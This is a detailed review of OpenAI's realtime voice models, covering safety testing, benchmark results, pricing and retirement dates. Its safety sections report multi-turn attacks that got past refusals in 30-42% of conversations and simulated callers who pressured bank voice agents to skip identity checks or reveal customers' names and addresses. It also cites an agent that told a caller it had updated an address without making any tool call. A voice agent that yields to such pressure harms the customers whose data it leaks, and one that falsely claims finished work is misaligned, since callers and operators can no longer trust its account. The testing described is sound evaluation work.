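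OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's risks and safety tests, describes the risks particular to voice. For the report, more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, looked for ways GPT-4o could cause harm.

A model that can copy a voice from a short clip could help a fraudster impersonate someone's relative or boss. In rare cases GPT-4o copied a voice unprompted. In one test it shouted "No!" and continued in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI trained the model to use only preset voices and added a classifier that blocks speech in any other voice. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and only 4 to 5% of its alarms were false.

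Preset voices do little against other kinds of phone fraud. Someone posing as a bank employee doesn't need to sound like a particular person, so protection against such calls depends more on OpenAI's usage rules and monitoring.

Another risk was that the model might identify people by their voices, which could expose private individuals or help with surveillance. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse such requests, and it did so in 98% of the cases where it should have, up from 83% for an early version. It was still meant to answer requests to identify famous quotations, such as Abraham Lincoln's "four score and seven years ago". It answered 83% of these and refused the rest.

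GPT-4o could also draw unfair conclusions about a speaker. OpenAI wanted the model to refuse to guess traits that a recording can't reveal, such as intelligence or religion, and to answer cautiously about traits that it plausibly can, such as an accent. The model responded correctly 84% of the time, up from 60%.

For most of these tests, OpenAI used synthetic speech as input and scored only the text of the replies. It acknowledged that real callers' intonation and background noise could lead to different behaviour.

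### Custom voices and watermarks

Eligible customers can now create up to 20 custom voices for the Realtime API, as well as use preset ones. They make these voices from recordings of no more than 60 seconds each. OpenAI also requires a separate recording of the speaker reading a fixed consent statement in one of 16 languages, and the voices in the two recordings must match. This makes it harder to copy someone's voice from an online interview, which won't contain the statement. Developers can't create custom voices under zero data retention.

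OpenAI also lets developers generate a voice from a written description, but only for GPT-Live. They may not ask for an imitation of a named person or for a child's voice.

On 31 July 2026 OpenAI extended SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark for images, to "supported audio" from ChatGPT and the API, as an inaudible watermark. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) also announced that anyone could check an audio file with the company's public verification tool. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) confirms that the watermark covers supported audio from GPT-Live, but OpenAI's provenance pages don't specify whether it covers GPT-Realtime-2.

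The watermark wouldn't warn someone during a scam call. The victim would have to record the call and upload it afterwards to the tool that checks for the watermark, and OpenAI cautions that the tool may miss short or heavily modified clips. If the tool finds no watermark, the audio could still have come from OpenAI.

### No system card for the May models

OpenAI appears not to have published a system card or other safety evaluation for GPT-Realtime-2, GPT-Realtime-Translate or GPT-Realtime-Whisper. The launch announcement links to none. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed a card for GPT-Live-1.1 but none for the May models, although the page shows only recent entries.

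Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that GPT-Realtime-2 came with a system card that rated its risk "Medium". The same article wrongly presents Cedar and Marin as new voices, and "medium" was the highest rating in GPT-4o's system card, so the writer may have confused the two models.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card*, published in July 2026, describes tests on synthetic speech and on real audio from users who had agreed to share it. The researchers chose difficult cases, including ones where ChatGPT's previous voice models had responded badly, and GPT-Live generally did as well as those models or better. Internal and external testers also examined impersonation, speaker identification, emotional reliance and scams. GPT-Live has a different design from GPT-Realtime-2, so its results can't replace tests of the older model.

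### Outside tests of safe behaviour

Voice models can be very good at refusing harmful requests made directly. NVIDIA's model in *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) refused all 520 spoken requests in one benchmark. Some models did much worse when the speaker tried to get around their rules. In *AHELM* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 53% of such attempts, while two preview versions of GPT-4o's audio model refused 98% and 99%.

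The most detailed safety figures for GPT-Realtime-2 come from a competitor, Alibaba's Qwen team, in *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026). GPT-Realtime-2 responded safely to 88.6% of 939 risky English prompts and 81.6% of 2,726 Chinese ones. It was less reliable against attackers who kept trying over several turns, who succeeded in 30% of 200 English conversations and 42% of 200 Chinese ones, compared with 23.5% and 26% for Qwen's own model.

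The researchers also combined single questions and longer conversations into ten risk categories. The table gives the percentage of cases each model handled safely.

| Risk | GPT-Realtime-2 | Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 92% | 91% |
| Help with illegal activities | 88% | 95% |
| Privacy and sensitive information | 87% | 93% |
| Discrimination and bias | 84% | 90% |
| Fraud and manipulation | 82% | 93% |
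| Violence and physical harm | 81% | 85% |
| Hate and abuse | 79% | 93% |
| Mental health crises | 75% | 86% |
| False or misleading information | 72% | 84% |
| Emotional dependency and posing as human-like | 72% | 87% |

GPT-Realtime-2's low scores on emotional dependency and mental health crises matter more for a companion app than for a shop's order line. The Qwen team wrote some of the tests, which may have favoured its own model. When five people tried to provoke unsafe answers, GPT-Realtime-2 stayed safe in 48 of 50 conversations and Qwen's model in 46. The team scored text, so the results don't show whether a model's tone of voice was appropriate.

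Voice agents for businesses also have to protect customers from callers who impersonate them. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 voice agents, including one built on GPT-Realtime-2, by having simulated callers phone the card service of a fictional bank. In 32 of the 100 scenarios, the caller pressured the agent, for example to skip an identity check. GPT-Realtime-2 handled 69.8% of these calls correctly, slightly below the average of 73.4%, although it did better than any other agent on simple calls. The researchers work for Veris AI, which runs the simulation platform. They used a language model to grade the calls and caution against treating small differences as a ranking.

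Direct attempts to get past the identity check rarely worked on any of the agents. When callers claimed to be bank employees, for instance, the agents responded correctly in 32 of 33 calls. The agents were much worse at keeping information confidential, succeeding in only 11 of the 33 calls where someone tried to get a customer's name or address. Meyer and colleagues point out that an agent can refuse to change an account and still reveal something that helps the caller pass the check.

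The bank's agents could look up a customer's record before the caller had passed the check, so the model already had the details it was supposed to protect. A developer could reduce this risk with a tool that takes all the caller's answers at once and returns only whether they match.

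## What the launch benchmarks measured

OpenAI's launch announcement cites two benchmark results for GPT-Realtime-2. The model scored "15.2% higher" than GPT-Realtime-1.5 on Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken logic puzzles made by Artificial Analysis, and "13.8% higher" on Audio MultiChallenge, which tests how well a model keeps track of a conversation. Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, made Audio MultiChallenge.

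Artificial Analysis also published results for two tests that OpenAI left out of the announcement. Conversational Dynamics covers turn-taking, and τ-Voice ("tau-voice") simulates customer service calls. GPT-Realtime-2 barely improved on its predecessor in either.

### Big Bench Audio

Big Bench Audio contains 1,000 questions read by synthetic voices, 250 in each of four categories. In one category, the model must decide whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point. In one question, the walker takes ten steps forward, turns round, takes four steps and then six more, and turns round again, which leads back to the start because the four and six steps cancel out the first ten. In the other three categories, the model must judge whether an argument is logically valid, count the items of some kind in a list, or work out whether the last person in a chain is telling the truth when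 each person says whether the one before lies.

The model answers aloud, and a language model compares the answer with the official one. The test includes no background noise, follow-up questions or tool calls. Three of the four categories have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed at random would score at least 37.5%.

Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) introduced the test to measure how much reasoning ability a model loses when it works in speech. GPT-4o answered 92% of the questions correctly in text, but its speech-to-speech version answered only 66% correctly. A cascade built from Whisper, GPT-4o and a synthesiser lost very little accuracy. Developers therefore had a good reason to prefer a cascade for hard questions.

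GPT-Realtime-2 scored 96.6% at high reasoning effort, higher than GPT-4o had scored in text. GPT-Realtime-1.5 has 81.4% on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. The difference is 15.2, so OpenAI's "15.2% higher" means percentage points. The relative gain is larger:

(96.6 − 81.4) / 81.4 = 18.7%

In terms of mistakes, the older model got 186 of the 1,000 questions wrong and the newer one 34.

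### The price of thinking

At minimal effort, GPT-Realtime-2 scored 71.8%, almost ten points *below* GPT-Realtime-1.5. It was also slower than the older model, even with so little reasoning.

| Model and effort | Big Bench Audio | Time to first audio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 81.4% | 0.82 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal | 71.8% | 1.12 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high | 96.6% | 2.33 s |

Going from minimal to high reasoning effort raised the score by 24.8 points, the average delay by 1.21 seconds, and the cost of running the test from $3.07 to $4.14 per hour of input audio. The delays are averages over the test's puzzles, so a question about opening hours might need less reasoning and get a quicker reply.

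OpenAI measured the 15.2-point gain at high effort and the 13.8-point gain at xhigh. Neither is the default setting, which is low. Artificial Analysis lists results for minimal, medium and high effort, but not for low. Minimal effort scored 71.8% and medium scored 93.3%, so low probably falls between them. GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 81.4%, near the middle of that range, so these figures don't show whether a developer who switches models and keeps the default setting will get better reasoning.

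### Audio MultiChallenge

Audio MultiChallenge uses human speech, with all its hesitations and background sounds. Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025), in *Audio MultiChallenge*, describe 452 English conversations of three to eight turns, recorded by 47 speakers. Each conversation tests one of four skills:

- **Inference memory** means using an earlier detail that the user doesn't repeat. For example, heavy rain is audible in the first recording, and the user later asks what to wear.
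- **Instruction retention** means following a rule throughout the conversation, such as changing the format of the answers only after the user says a particular phrase.
- **Self-coherence** means not abandoning a correct statement just because the user questions it.
- **Voice editing** means applying spoken corrections, such as "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six."

The researchers supply the earlier turns of the conversation, with the user's as audio and the assistant's as text, and score only the model's reply to the user's last turn. Every model therefore responds to the same conversation, but this method doesn't test delay or interruptions.

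The people who recorded the conversations also wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria for each final reply, almost four on average. OpenAI's text model o4-mini checks the reply against them, and the model being tested fails the conversation if its reply misses even one. The August 2025 model, gpt-realtime, met 63% of the criteria when it answered in speech but passed only 20% of the conversations.

GPT-Realtime-2 passed 48.45% of the test's conversations at xhigh effort, and GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed 34.73%. The test includes only conversations in which GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro made a mistake, because the speakers kept talking to one of those models until it did. The score therefore doesn't mean that a voice agent built on GPT-Realtime-2 would fail half of its ordinary calls.

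OpenAI's "13.8% higher" again means percentage points. The exact difference is 13.72, and OpenAI probably got 13.8 by rounding both scores before subtracting. The relative gain is nearly three times as large as the advertised number:

(48.45 − 34.73) / 34.73 = 39.5%

Taken literally, OpenAI's wording understates both results. The improvement is too large to be due to chance, since Scale AI's *AudioMultiChallenge* leaderboard lists a margin of error of 4.4 points for the older model, and the newer model's should be similar.

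Most of the gain came from one of the four skills. Latent Space quotes Scale AI as reporting that the pass rate for instruction retention rose from 36.7% to 70.8%. The test has 120 of these conversations, so the percentages correspond to the following numbers:

| | GPT-Realtime-1.5 | GPT-Realtime-2 (xhigh) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 44 of 120 | 85 of 120 |
| Other three skills | 113 of 332 | 134 of 332 |
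| **All conversations** | **157 of 452** | **219 of 452** |

Instruction retention accounts for 41 of the 62 additional passes. Outside that category, the pass rate rose from 34% to 40%. This pattern fits OpenAI's warning that GPT-Realtime-2 follows prompts more literally. The result is encouraging for a shop whose agent has to follow a returns policy throughout a call, but it is weaker evidence that the agent will notice when a customer changes an order from four items to six.

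Long calls may also be harder than the overall score suggests. In tests that predate GPT-Realtime-2, Scale AI found that performance dropped as the user's total speaking time increased. In the few conversations with more than eight minutes of user audio, the models' average pass rate was about 13%.

### Conversational Dynamics

Artificial Analysis took this test from two early editions of Full-Duplex-Bench, the series that also produced Lin and colleagues' test of hesitant callers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, it covers four situations:

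| What the user does | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Pauses partway through a turn | Stay silent |
| Finishes a turn | Start its reply |
| Interrupts with a question or a new topic | Respond to the interruption |
| Says "yeah" or "mm-hmm" while the model is talking | Keep talking |

If a customer at a clothes shop says "My order number is...", stops to find the email and then reads out the number, the agent passes the test by staying silent during the pause.

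GPT-Realtime-2 scored 96.1% at minimal reasoning effort, the highest result at the time, and 95.3% at high effort. GPT-Realtime-1.5 and the cheaper GPT Realtime Mini had both scored 95.7%, so the new model did about as well as the old ones, and more reasoning did not improve its score.

These high scores are hard to reconcile with *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often GPT-Realtime-1.5 correctly ignored three kinds of sound: a listener's "mm-hmm", a cough or sneeze, and a remark to someone else in the room. The average was 6%, so the model could have ignored "mm-hmm" at most about 18% of the time, and only if it always failed on the other two. Artificial Analysis gave the same model 95.7% overall, which implies a score of at least 83% for "mm-hmm" if the four situations count equally.

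The two teams may have used different interruption settings, or counted a brief stop differently. The low score is consistent with the Realtime API's default behaviour, which cancels the reply when any speech is detected. A developer whose callers often say "okay" while listening would do better to test this directly than to rely on either number.

### τ-Voice

τ-Voice measures whether an agent actually gets the job done. Ray and colleagues, most of whom work for Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, adapted 278 tasks from an existing text benchmark: 114 in retail, 114 in telecoms and 50 for an airline. The agent receives a company's policy and tools, and another language model plays the customer. Software gives the customer a synthetic voice, often with a strong accent, and then adds street noise, phone-line compression and short gaps in the sound.

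In one retail task, a customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. Ray and colleagues show how the call went with an older Google model, Gemini Live:

1. The customer begins, "Hi, I have two problems." The agent says "Hello!" over the next sentence.
2. The agent asks which problem to deal with first. The customer answers before the agent has finished speaking, and the agent stops but then says nothing for five seconds.
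3. While the agent is confirming the exchange, the customer says "Give me a moment" to someone else. The agent breaks off and replies, "Sure, take your time."
4. The agent lists some other puzzles. The customer says "mm-hmm", and this time the agent correctly continues.

None of these slips fails the task by itself. After the call, software compares the shop's database with the correct final state. Some tasks also require the agent to have told the customer certain things. If the agent exchanges the puzzle but leaves the old address in place, it fails the whole task.

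Artificial Analysis ran the test with GPT-Realtime-2 at three levels of effort:

| Model and effort | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 38.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal | 30.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, medium | 37.4% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high | 39.8% |

At high effort, GPT-Realtime-2 beat its predecessor by one percentage point, or about three tasks out of 278, which is too little to show any improvement. At minimal effort it did clearly worse. It did best on the airline tasks, where it scored 63%, the highest of any model, so it can have completed at most about a third of the retail and telecoms tasks.

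The result also gives context for OpenAI's phrase "GPT-5-class reasoning". In Ray and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in text, while GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 35% under realistic audio conditions. Those conditions explain less than half of the gap. With clear audio, an American accent and no interruptions, GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 49% of the tasks, still 36 points behind GPT-5.

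Ray and colleagues looked for the causes of 91 failed calls handled by OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models. The agent's first serious mistake was a reasoning error in 29 calls and a transcription error in 26. Many calls never got past the identity check because the agent got a name or email address wrong even after the caller had spelled it out. In 12 calls the agent made something up. In one of these, it told the customer "I've updated your shipping address" without having made a tool call.

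Better reasoning can't recover a misheard letter, which may partly explain why GPT-Realtime-2's large gain on logic puzzles didn't carry over to these calls. Reading names and codes back to the caller, as OpenAI recommends, would probably help more.

τ-Voice has its own limits. All the calls are in English, the accents are synthetic, and the simulated customer is more patient than a real one and never forgets a detail. The tools respond instantly. Real callers would probably make the scores worse.

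### Rivals at launch

GPT-Realtime-2's three main competitors in these tests were Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 from xAI, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live from Google, and Step-Audio R1.1 Realtime from the Chinese company StepFun. The table gives scores from around the launch. GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini ran at high effort, except on Audio MultiChallenge, where GPT-Realtime-2 ran at xhigh and Gemini with its thinking mode on.

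| | GPT-Realtime-2 | Grok | Gemini | Step-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | 96.6% | 97.1% | 96.6% | 97.6% |
| Audio MultiChallenge | 48.45% | Not tested | 36.06% | Not tested |
| Conversational Dynamics | 95.3% | 77.8% | 74.3% | Not listed |
| τ-Voice | 39.8% | 52.1% | 37.7% | Not listed |
| Time to first audio | 2.33 s | 1.25 s | 2.98 s | 1.51 s |

The four models scored within one percentage point of each other on Big Bench Audio, so the test no longer helped developers much in choosing between them. Delays were more informative, as Grok and Step-Audio started speaking about a second sooner than GPT-Realtime-2 while scoring slightly higher.

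xAI's *Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0* (2026) attributes this speed to reasoning in the background, which the company says adds nothing to the delay. That can't be the whole explanation for Grok's lead in τ-Voice, but Sierra's *𝜏-voice* also credits reasoning for the model's large improvement over xAI's previous one.

GPT-Realtime-2 ranked first on Audio MultiChallenge, but only among models that answer in speech, and Scale AI had not tested Grok or Step-Audio. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which takes in audio but answers in text, had already passed 54.65% of the conversations.

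Grok had a substantial lead on τ-Voice, but its size depends on who ran the test. Grok scored 67% on Sierra's own leaderboard, 15 points higher than in Artificial Analysis's test. The two used different synthetic callers because Sierra keeps its official voices private, and Artificial Analysis made its own from Sierra's public instructions. It is unclear whether this explains the 15-point gap, so scores from the two leaderboards aren't directly comparable.

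In June 2026 Artificial Analysis combined three of the tests, excluding Audio MultiChallenge, into one index using a simple average. GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort came first with 77.2%, ahead of Grok with 75.7% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-Realtime-2's lead came entirely from Conversational Dynamics. Grok had the higher average on the other two tests, 74.6% to 68.2%, so a company that cared mostly about completed orders would have had reason to choose Grok.

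### The leaderboards in December 2026

Artificial Analysis removed Conversational Dynamics from the index in August 2026 and added two measures based on live calls with people. By early December, GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort ranked 12th on the revised index with 72.5, and Phonic 1.1 led with 90.1.

GPT-Realtime-2's scores on the original tests hadn't changed, but newer models had overtaken it. Its 96.6% on Big Bench Audio was now joint 13th, and Ming-3.0-audio-flash was first with 99.8%. On Conversational Dynamics, StepAudio 3 Realtime led with 98.9%, while GPT-Realtime-2's best score was 96.1%.

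Phonic 1.1 also had the highest τ-Voice score, 82.8%. Artificial Analysis has since moved to a second version of that test, with 50 tasks in each domain and a new simulated caller, and warns against comparing scores across versions. GPT-Realtime-2's 39.8% is from the first version, so the gap between the two models may be smaller than it looks.

In the live calls, people attempt the same task with two models without knowing which is which, and then choose the one they prefer. Artificial Analysis converts the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess, and sets GPT-Realtime-1.5 at 1,000. GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort has 943. A gap of that size means that people would prefer the newer model about 42% of the time:

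1 / (1 + 10^((1000 − 943) / 400)) = 0.42

Artificial Analysis's ratings have margins of error of up to 75 points, so the older model may not be ahead, but they provide no evidence that callers preferred the new one. GPT-Realtime-2 did make the correct final tool calls in 89.8% of the live conversations. This is far above its τ-Voice score, but the live tasks, such as booking a dental check-up, were much simpler.

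The delay to first audio that Artificial Analysis lists at high effort has also fallen by about half since May, to 1.14 seconds, which is almost the same as at minimal effort. Its benchmark changelog lists no change to how it times replies. OpenAI may have made the model faster, or the model may now speak a preamble before it reasons, in which case the measurement would end before the caller hears an answer.

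## The July 2026 updates and retirement dates

In the τ-Voice tests, many customer calls failed because the agent misheard a name or an email address. OpenAI's first update to GPT-Realtime-2, released as GPT-Realtime-2.1 on 6 July 2026, was partly aimed at this problem. OpenAI's *New Realtime models on the API* lists better recognition of letters and digits, and better handling of silence, noise and interruptions. GPT-Realtime-2.1 launched at the same price as GPT-Realtime-2.

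OpenAI gave no figures for these improvements. One developer replied asking for a change log, and another compared the two models' published details and found no major difference.

### Why spoken order codes are hard

In an ordinary sentence, the surrounding words help identify an unclear one. If a customer at the clothes shop wants to return a "blue ja...", the last word is almost certainly "jacket". In an order code, any letter or digit could come next, so the surrounding characters don't help. The names of B, D, P and T differ only in a brief opening consonant, and many phone lines cut the high frequencies that distinguish F from S. People also say "oh" for zero and "double three" for 33.

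Small error rates add up over a whole code. If a model gets each character right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets an eight-character code completely right only 85% of the time:

0.98^8 ≈ 0.85

At 99% per character, the figure is 92%.

A model can also recognize every digit and still change the number. In the forum thread *Unexpected Auto-Correction of Phone Numbers in gpt-realtime-2 Model*, a developer reported that GPT-Realtime-2 altered phone numbers to make them ten digits long. It added a digit from elsewhere in the number when a caller gave nine, and dropped one when a caller gave eleven. This is worse than passing on the wrong number of digits, because the developer's software would reject a nine-digit number and the agent could ask again, but an altered ten-digit number passes the check. Reading the number back to the caller, as OpenAI recommends, would give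 them a chance to notice the change.

Pauses and background noise can also disrupt a spoken code. OpenAI doesn't explain what it changed in GPT-Realtime-2.1 to deal with any of these problems.

### How caching shortens the wait

On the same day, OpenAI announced that better caching had cut p95 latency by at least 25% across all its Realtime voice models, so developers who stayed with GPT-Realtime-2 should have benefited too.

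Caching, which makes long calls cheaper, also makes replies faster, because the server has less of the conversation to process each time. In the earlier example of a ten-minute call with 20 exchanges, the conversation reaches 8,700 audio tokens by the agent's last reply. If everything except the agent's previous reply and the customer's latest question is in the cache, the server processes only 450 of those tokens.

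Caching probably speeds up the slowest replies more than typical ones. Suppose the earlier conversation is cached for 90 of 100 replies, which start after 0.8 seconds, but not for the other ten, which start after 3 seconds. If better caching speeds up six of those ten to 0.8 seconds, p95 latency falls from 3 seconds to 0.8, but the median doesn't change. So a 25% cut in p95 latency doesn't mean most replies arrive 25% sooner. Caching also can't shorten the model's reasoning or a slow database search.

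### A smaller, cheaper voice model

OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini alongside GPT-Realtime-2.1 and describes it as a distilled reasoning model. In distillation, a large model answers many questions and a smaller one learns to reproduce its answers. The smaller model usually loses some ability but is faster and cheaper to run. OpenAI doesn't say which larger model it used, but it was probably GPT-Realtime-2.1.

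| Price per million tokens | GPT-Realtime-2.1 | GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Audio input | $32.00 | $10.00 |
| Cached audio input | $0.40 | $0.30 |
| Audio output | $64.00 | $20.00 |
| Text input | $4.00 | $0.60 |
| Text output | $24.00 | $2.40 |

The ten-minute call that cost 69 cents in audio with GPT-Realtime-2 would cost 23 cents with the mini, assuming caching works equally well. If OpenAI bills reasoning as text output, 500 reasoning tokens before each of the 20 replies would add 2.4 cents with the mini, compared with 24 cents with GPT-Realtime-2.

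The mini also has a larger context window than the model it replaces, which leaves much more room for long calls. OpenAI's *gpt-realtime-mini* lists 32,000 tokens for the older model, while OpenAI's *GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini* lists 128,000 for the new one, the same as GPT-Realtime-2. OpenAI also claims that the mini recognises letters and digits better than GPT-Realtime-2 does, which would make it attractive for a shop's order line, but the announcement includes no test scores to support this claim.

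### Developers' trouble with the new mini

In the thread *Model gpt-realtime-2.1-mini not calling function tools in SIP Realtime*, a user reported that their phone agent stopped making tool calls after they switched from the old mini to the new one, changing only the model name. The agent took orders for gas deliveries in Portuguese. It was supposed to ask for the product, quantity and address, read the order back, and then call a tool to register it. The new mini collected and confirmed the order as before, but then told the caller that it couldn't register it and suggested contacting human support or using WhatsApp.

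Another developer ran the user's code and found that the tool calls worked. A third, who was abandoning the old mini because the new one performed better, correctly suspected the prompt. It contained restrictions that the old mini had often ignored and the new one followed. After the user rewrote those restrictions, the tool calls worked again. The problem was another case of the literal reading that OpenAI warns about with GPT-Realtime-2, not a fault in the new mini's phone support. The user still had problems with the new mini's understanding of Portuguese and later switched to GPT-Live, OpenAI's full-duplex model.

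A team that makes sales calls had more lasting trouble. Its agent follows a fixed script with many branches, and the new mini kept announcing its progress, saying things like "Bringing you into the identity step". The team told it not to produce commentary, but it often did anyway. The model also took examples too literally. Given an instruction like "if the prospect agrees, e.g. 'Yes'", it sometimes matched the word instead of the meaning and skipped a step. Rewriting the prompt helped considerably, but the team still found the old mini more predictable.

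These are individual reports, and developers whose switch went smoothly have less reason to post. But the reports describe a real problem with changing models. A prompt can depend on the old model's mistakes without the developer knowing.

### GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe

On 28 July 2026, OpenAI released two transcription models. GPT-Live-Transcribe produces text while someone is speaking, as GPT-Realtime-Whisper does. GPT-Transcribe is mainly for finished recordings, but it can also work in a live session, where it transcribes each stretch of speech after the app commits it.

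Unlike GPT-Realtime-Whisper, both models accept a description of the recording as context, a list of keywords such as "AC-42", and more than one expected language, such as English and French for a shop in Montreal. In a live session, GPT-Transcribe also automatically uses its transcripts of earlier turns as context.

A keyword is only a hint, and it could lead the model to write a word that nobody said, so OpenAI recommends testing for this. A clinic that listed "metoprolol" would need to check that the name didn't appear when a patient mentioned a similar-sounding drug. Each keyword must also fit on one line and contain no angle brackets. One invalid keyword makes the server reject the whole request, so an app that loads product names from a database should check them first.

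In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-Live-Transcribe was modestly more accurate than GPT-Realtime-Whisper. Its error rate was 19.70% on Common Voice, about 3% fewer errors than the older model made, and 9.60% on real-world recordings, about 18% fewer. On a new benchmark that tests the use of context, OpenAI found that the model's "semantic accuracy" rose from 38.5% to 44.6% when it received a description of the recording. The announcement doesn't define this measure.

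GPT-Transcribe has the better-documented accuracy of the two. The Decoder reported that its word error rate in Artificial Analysis's test was 3.3%, 0.7 percentage points lower than gpt-4o-transcribe's, and that it costs 25% less. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had a lower error rate of 2.3%.

### Moving live captions to the new model

OpenAI's migration guide tells developers who use GPT-Realtime-Whisper for live captions to move to GPT-Live-Transcribe. They can keep the same connection and most of their code. The main changes are the model name and the new settings for context, keywords and languages. The guide recommends running the same recordings through the old model, the new model without these hints, and the new model with them, to see whether an improvement comes from the model or the hints.

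OpenAI's *GPT-Live-Transcribe* lists a price of $0.017 a minute, the same as GPT-Realtime-Whisper's. An app that needs text only after each pause could use GPT-Transcribe in a live session for about a quarter of that price. That option requires a WebSocket, whereas GPT-Live-Transcribe also works over WebRTC.

Neither new model does everything that the older transcription models can:

| Feature | Older model that has it | OpenAI's replacement |
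|---|---|---|
| Speaker labels | gpt-4o-transcribe-diarize | No equivalent in the new models |
| Times for individual words | whisper-1 | No equivalent in the new models |
| Ready-made subtitle files | whisper-1 | No equivalent in the new models |
| English translation of a recording | whisper-1 | A live translation session |

whisper-1 is the version of Whisper that OpenAI runs on its own servers. In July the migration guide advised developers who needed these features to keep using the older models. On 26 August, less than a month later, OpenAI announced that it would shut those models down.

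OpenAI's *Transcription* directs developers who translate recordings to the type of session that GPT-Realtime-Translate uses. They would have to stream each recording to the server instead of uploading a file, which would cost $2.04 per hour of audio. For subtitles, they could run the open version of Whisper themselves, since OpenAI can't withdraw the copies it has already published.

### Which models OpenAI is retiring

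A deprecated model works until its shutdown date, after which requests to it fail. The dates below are as of 26 November 2026 and come from endoflife.date, a website that tracks how long companies support their software.

| Models | Notice | Shutdown | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-realtime | 20 July 2026 | 20 January 2027 | GPT-Realtime-2.1 |
| gpt-realtime-mini | 20 July 2026 | 20 January 2027 | GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini |
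| GPT-Audio, GPT-Audio mini | 20 July 2026 | 20 January 2027 | GPT-Audio-1.5 |
| gpt-4o-mini-transcribe | 20 July 2026 | 20 January 2027 | Its December 2025 version |
| whisper-1, gpt-4o-transcribe, gpt-4o-transcribe-diarize | 26 August 2026 | 26 February 2027 | GPT-Live-Transcribe or GPT-Transcribe |
| TTS-1, TTS-1 HD, GPT-4o mini TTS | 1 October 2026 | 6 January 2027 | GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini |

The July advice on gpt-4o-mini-transcribe soon went out of date. OpenAI has since scheduled the December 2025 version for shutdown on 26 February 2027, so a developer who moved to it would gain only five weeks.

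The last row of the table lists OpenAI's speech synthesisers, which matter to anyone who still runs a cascade. Lin and colleagues built their cascade from Whisper, GPT-4o and an OpenAI synthesiser. GPT-4o is due to shut down on 14 January 2027, and a developer who uses OpenAI's hosted versions of all three would have to replace every part by the end of February.

Some developers asked OpenAI to keep gpt-realtime and its mini version. The planning-software developer whose tests had mostly failed with GPT-Realtime-2 found GPT-Realtime-2.1 even worse. In the thread *Gpt-realtime now shows "Deprecated"*, the developer argued that the newer models suit open-ended conversation, while the planning product needs the same command to produce the same tool call every time. Someone posting there about the sales-call problems asked for either more time or a way to turn off commentary completely. The January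 retirement dates were still in place in late November.

GPT-Realtime-1.5 may be easier for these developers to move to. It doesn't reason before responding, and endoflife.date lists no shutdown date for it. In the planning-software developer's tests, it did worse than gpt-realtime but far better than GPT-Realtime-2.

### The three May models

As of 26 November 2026, none of the three May models had a shutdown date. Endoflife.date listed all three as active. In early November, OpenAI's API reference gave shutdown dates for the older transcription models but not for GPT-Realtime-Whisper.

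GPT-Realtime-Whisper looks the most likely of the three to be retired first, because OpenAI no longer recommends it for new projects and its successor costs the same. GPT-Realtime-2 also has a successor at the same price. GPT-Realtime-Translate seems safer because endoflife.date lists no newer OpenAI model made for translation, and OpenAI is directing whisper-1's translation users to it.

According to endoflife.date, OpenAI usually gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants. The voice and transcription models in the July and August notices got six months, but GPT-4o and the speech synthesis models got only about three. A company that builds on one of the May models should therefore be ready to replace it within three months of a notice.

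## Independent tests from August to November 2026

OpenAI published no scores showing that GPT-Realtime-2.1 recognises letters and digits better than GPT-Realtime-2. From August 2026, outside researchers tested how well voice agents collect such details and handle noise, interruptions and callers who want several things at once.

Few tests of voice agents check what the agent did, as opposed to what it said. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) reviewed 136 works on live spoken interaction published up to 2 October 2026. Only 13 of the 91 evaluations among them inspected a log of the agent's actions or the state of an outside system, such as a database. Weaker checks can overstate an agent's ability. For example, NVIDIA's *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* reports a score of 82.5% for choosing the right tool, but the model got the whole tool call right, including the details,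 only 33% of the time.

Only 5 of the 21 benchmarks that score completed tasks use real human speech, and just one of those 5, Lin and colleagues' test of hesitant callers, runs the tool calls. These counts may be slightly off, because Negi and colleagues used an AI assistant to propose many of the works and draft their classifications, which one author then approved. Most of the newer tests of OpenAI's models check the agent's actions, but nearly all their callers are synthetic.

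### Names, codes and addresses

Many τ-Voice calls failed because the agent got a name or an email address wrong. *TAU-ELICITATION* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tests separately whether agents get these details right. Ray, who led the work on τ-Voice, works for Sierra, and Barres works for Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies.

Their benchmark, τ-Elicitation, has 200 tasks, 20 for each of ten kinds of information. In each task, the agent calls someone back about a gap in their record. If the missing item is an email address, the call goes like this:

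1. The agent asks for the address, and the caller says it.
2. The agent logs what it understood. It can then ask the caller to spell the address, read it back, or do neither.
3. The agent submits the address. It has only one chance to do this.
4. Software compares the submission with the correct address. One wrong character fails the task.

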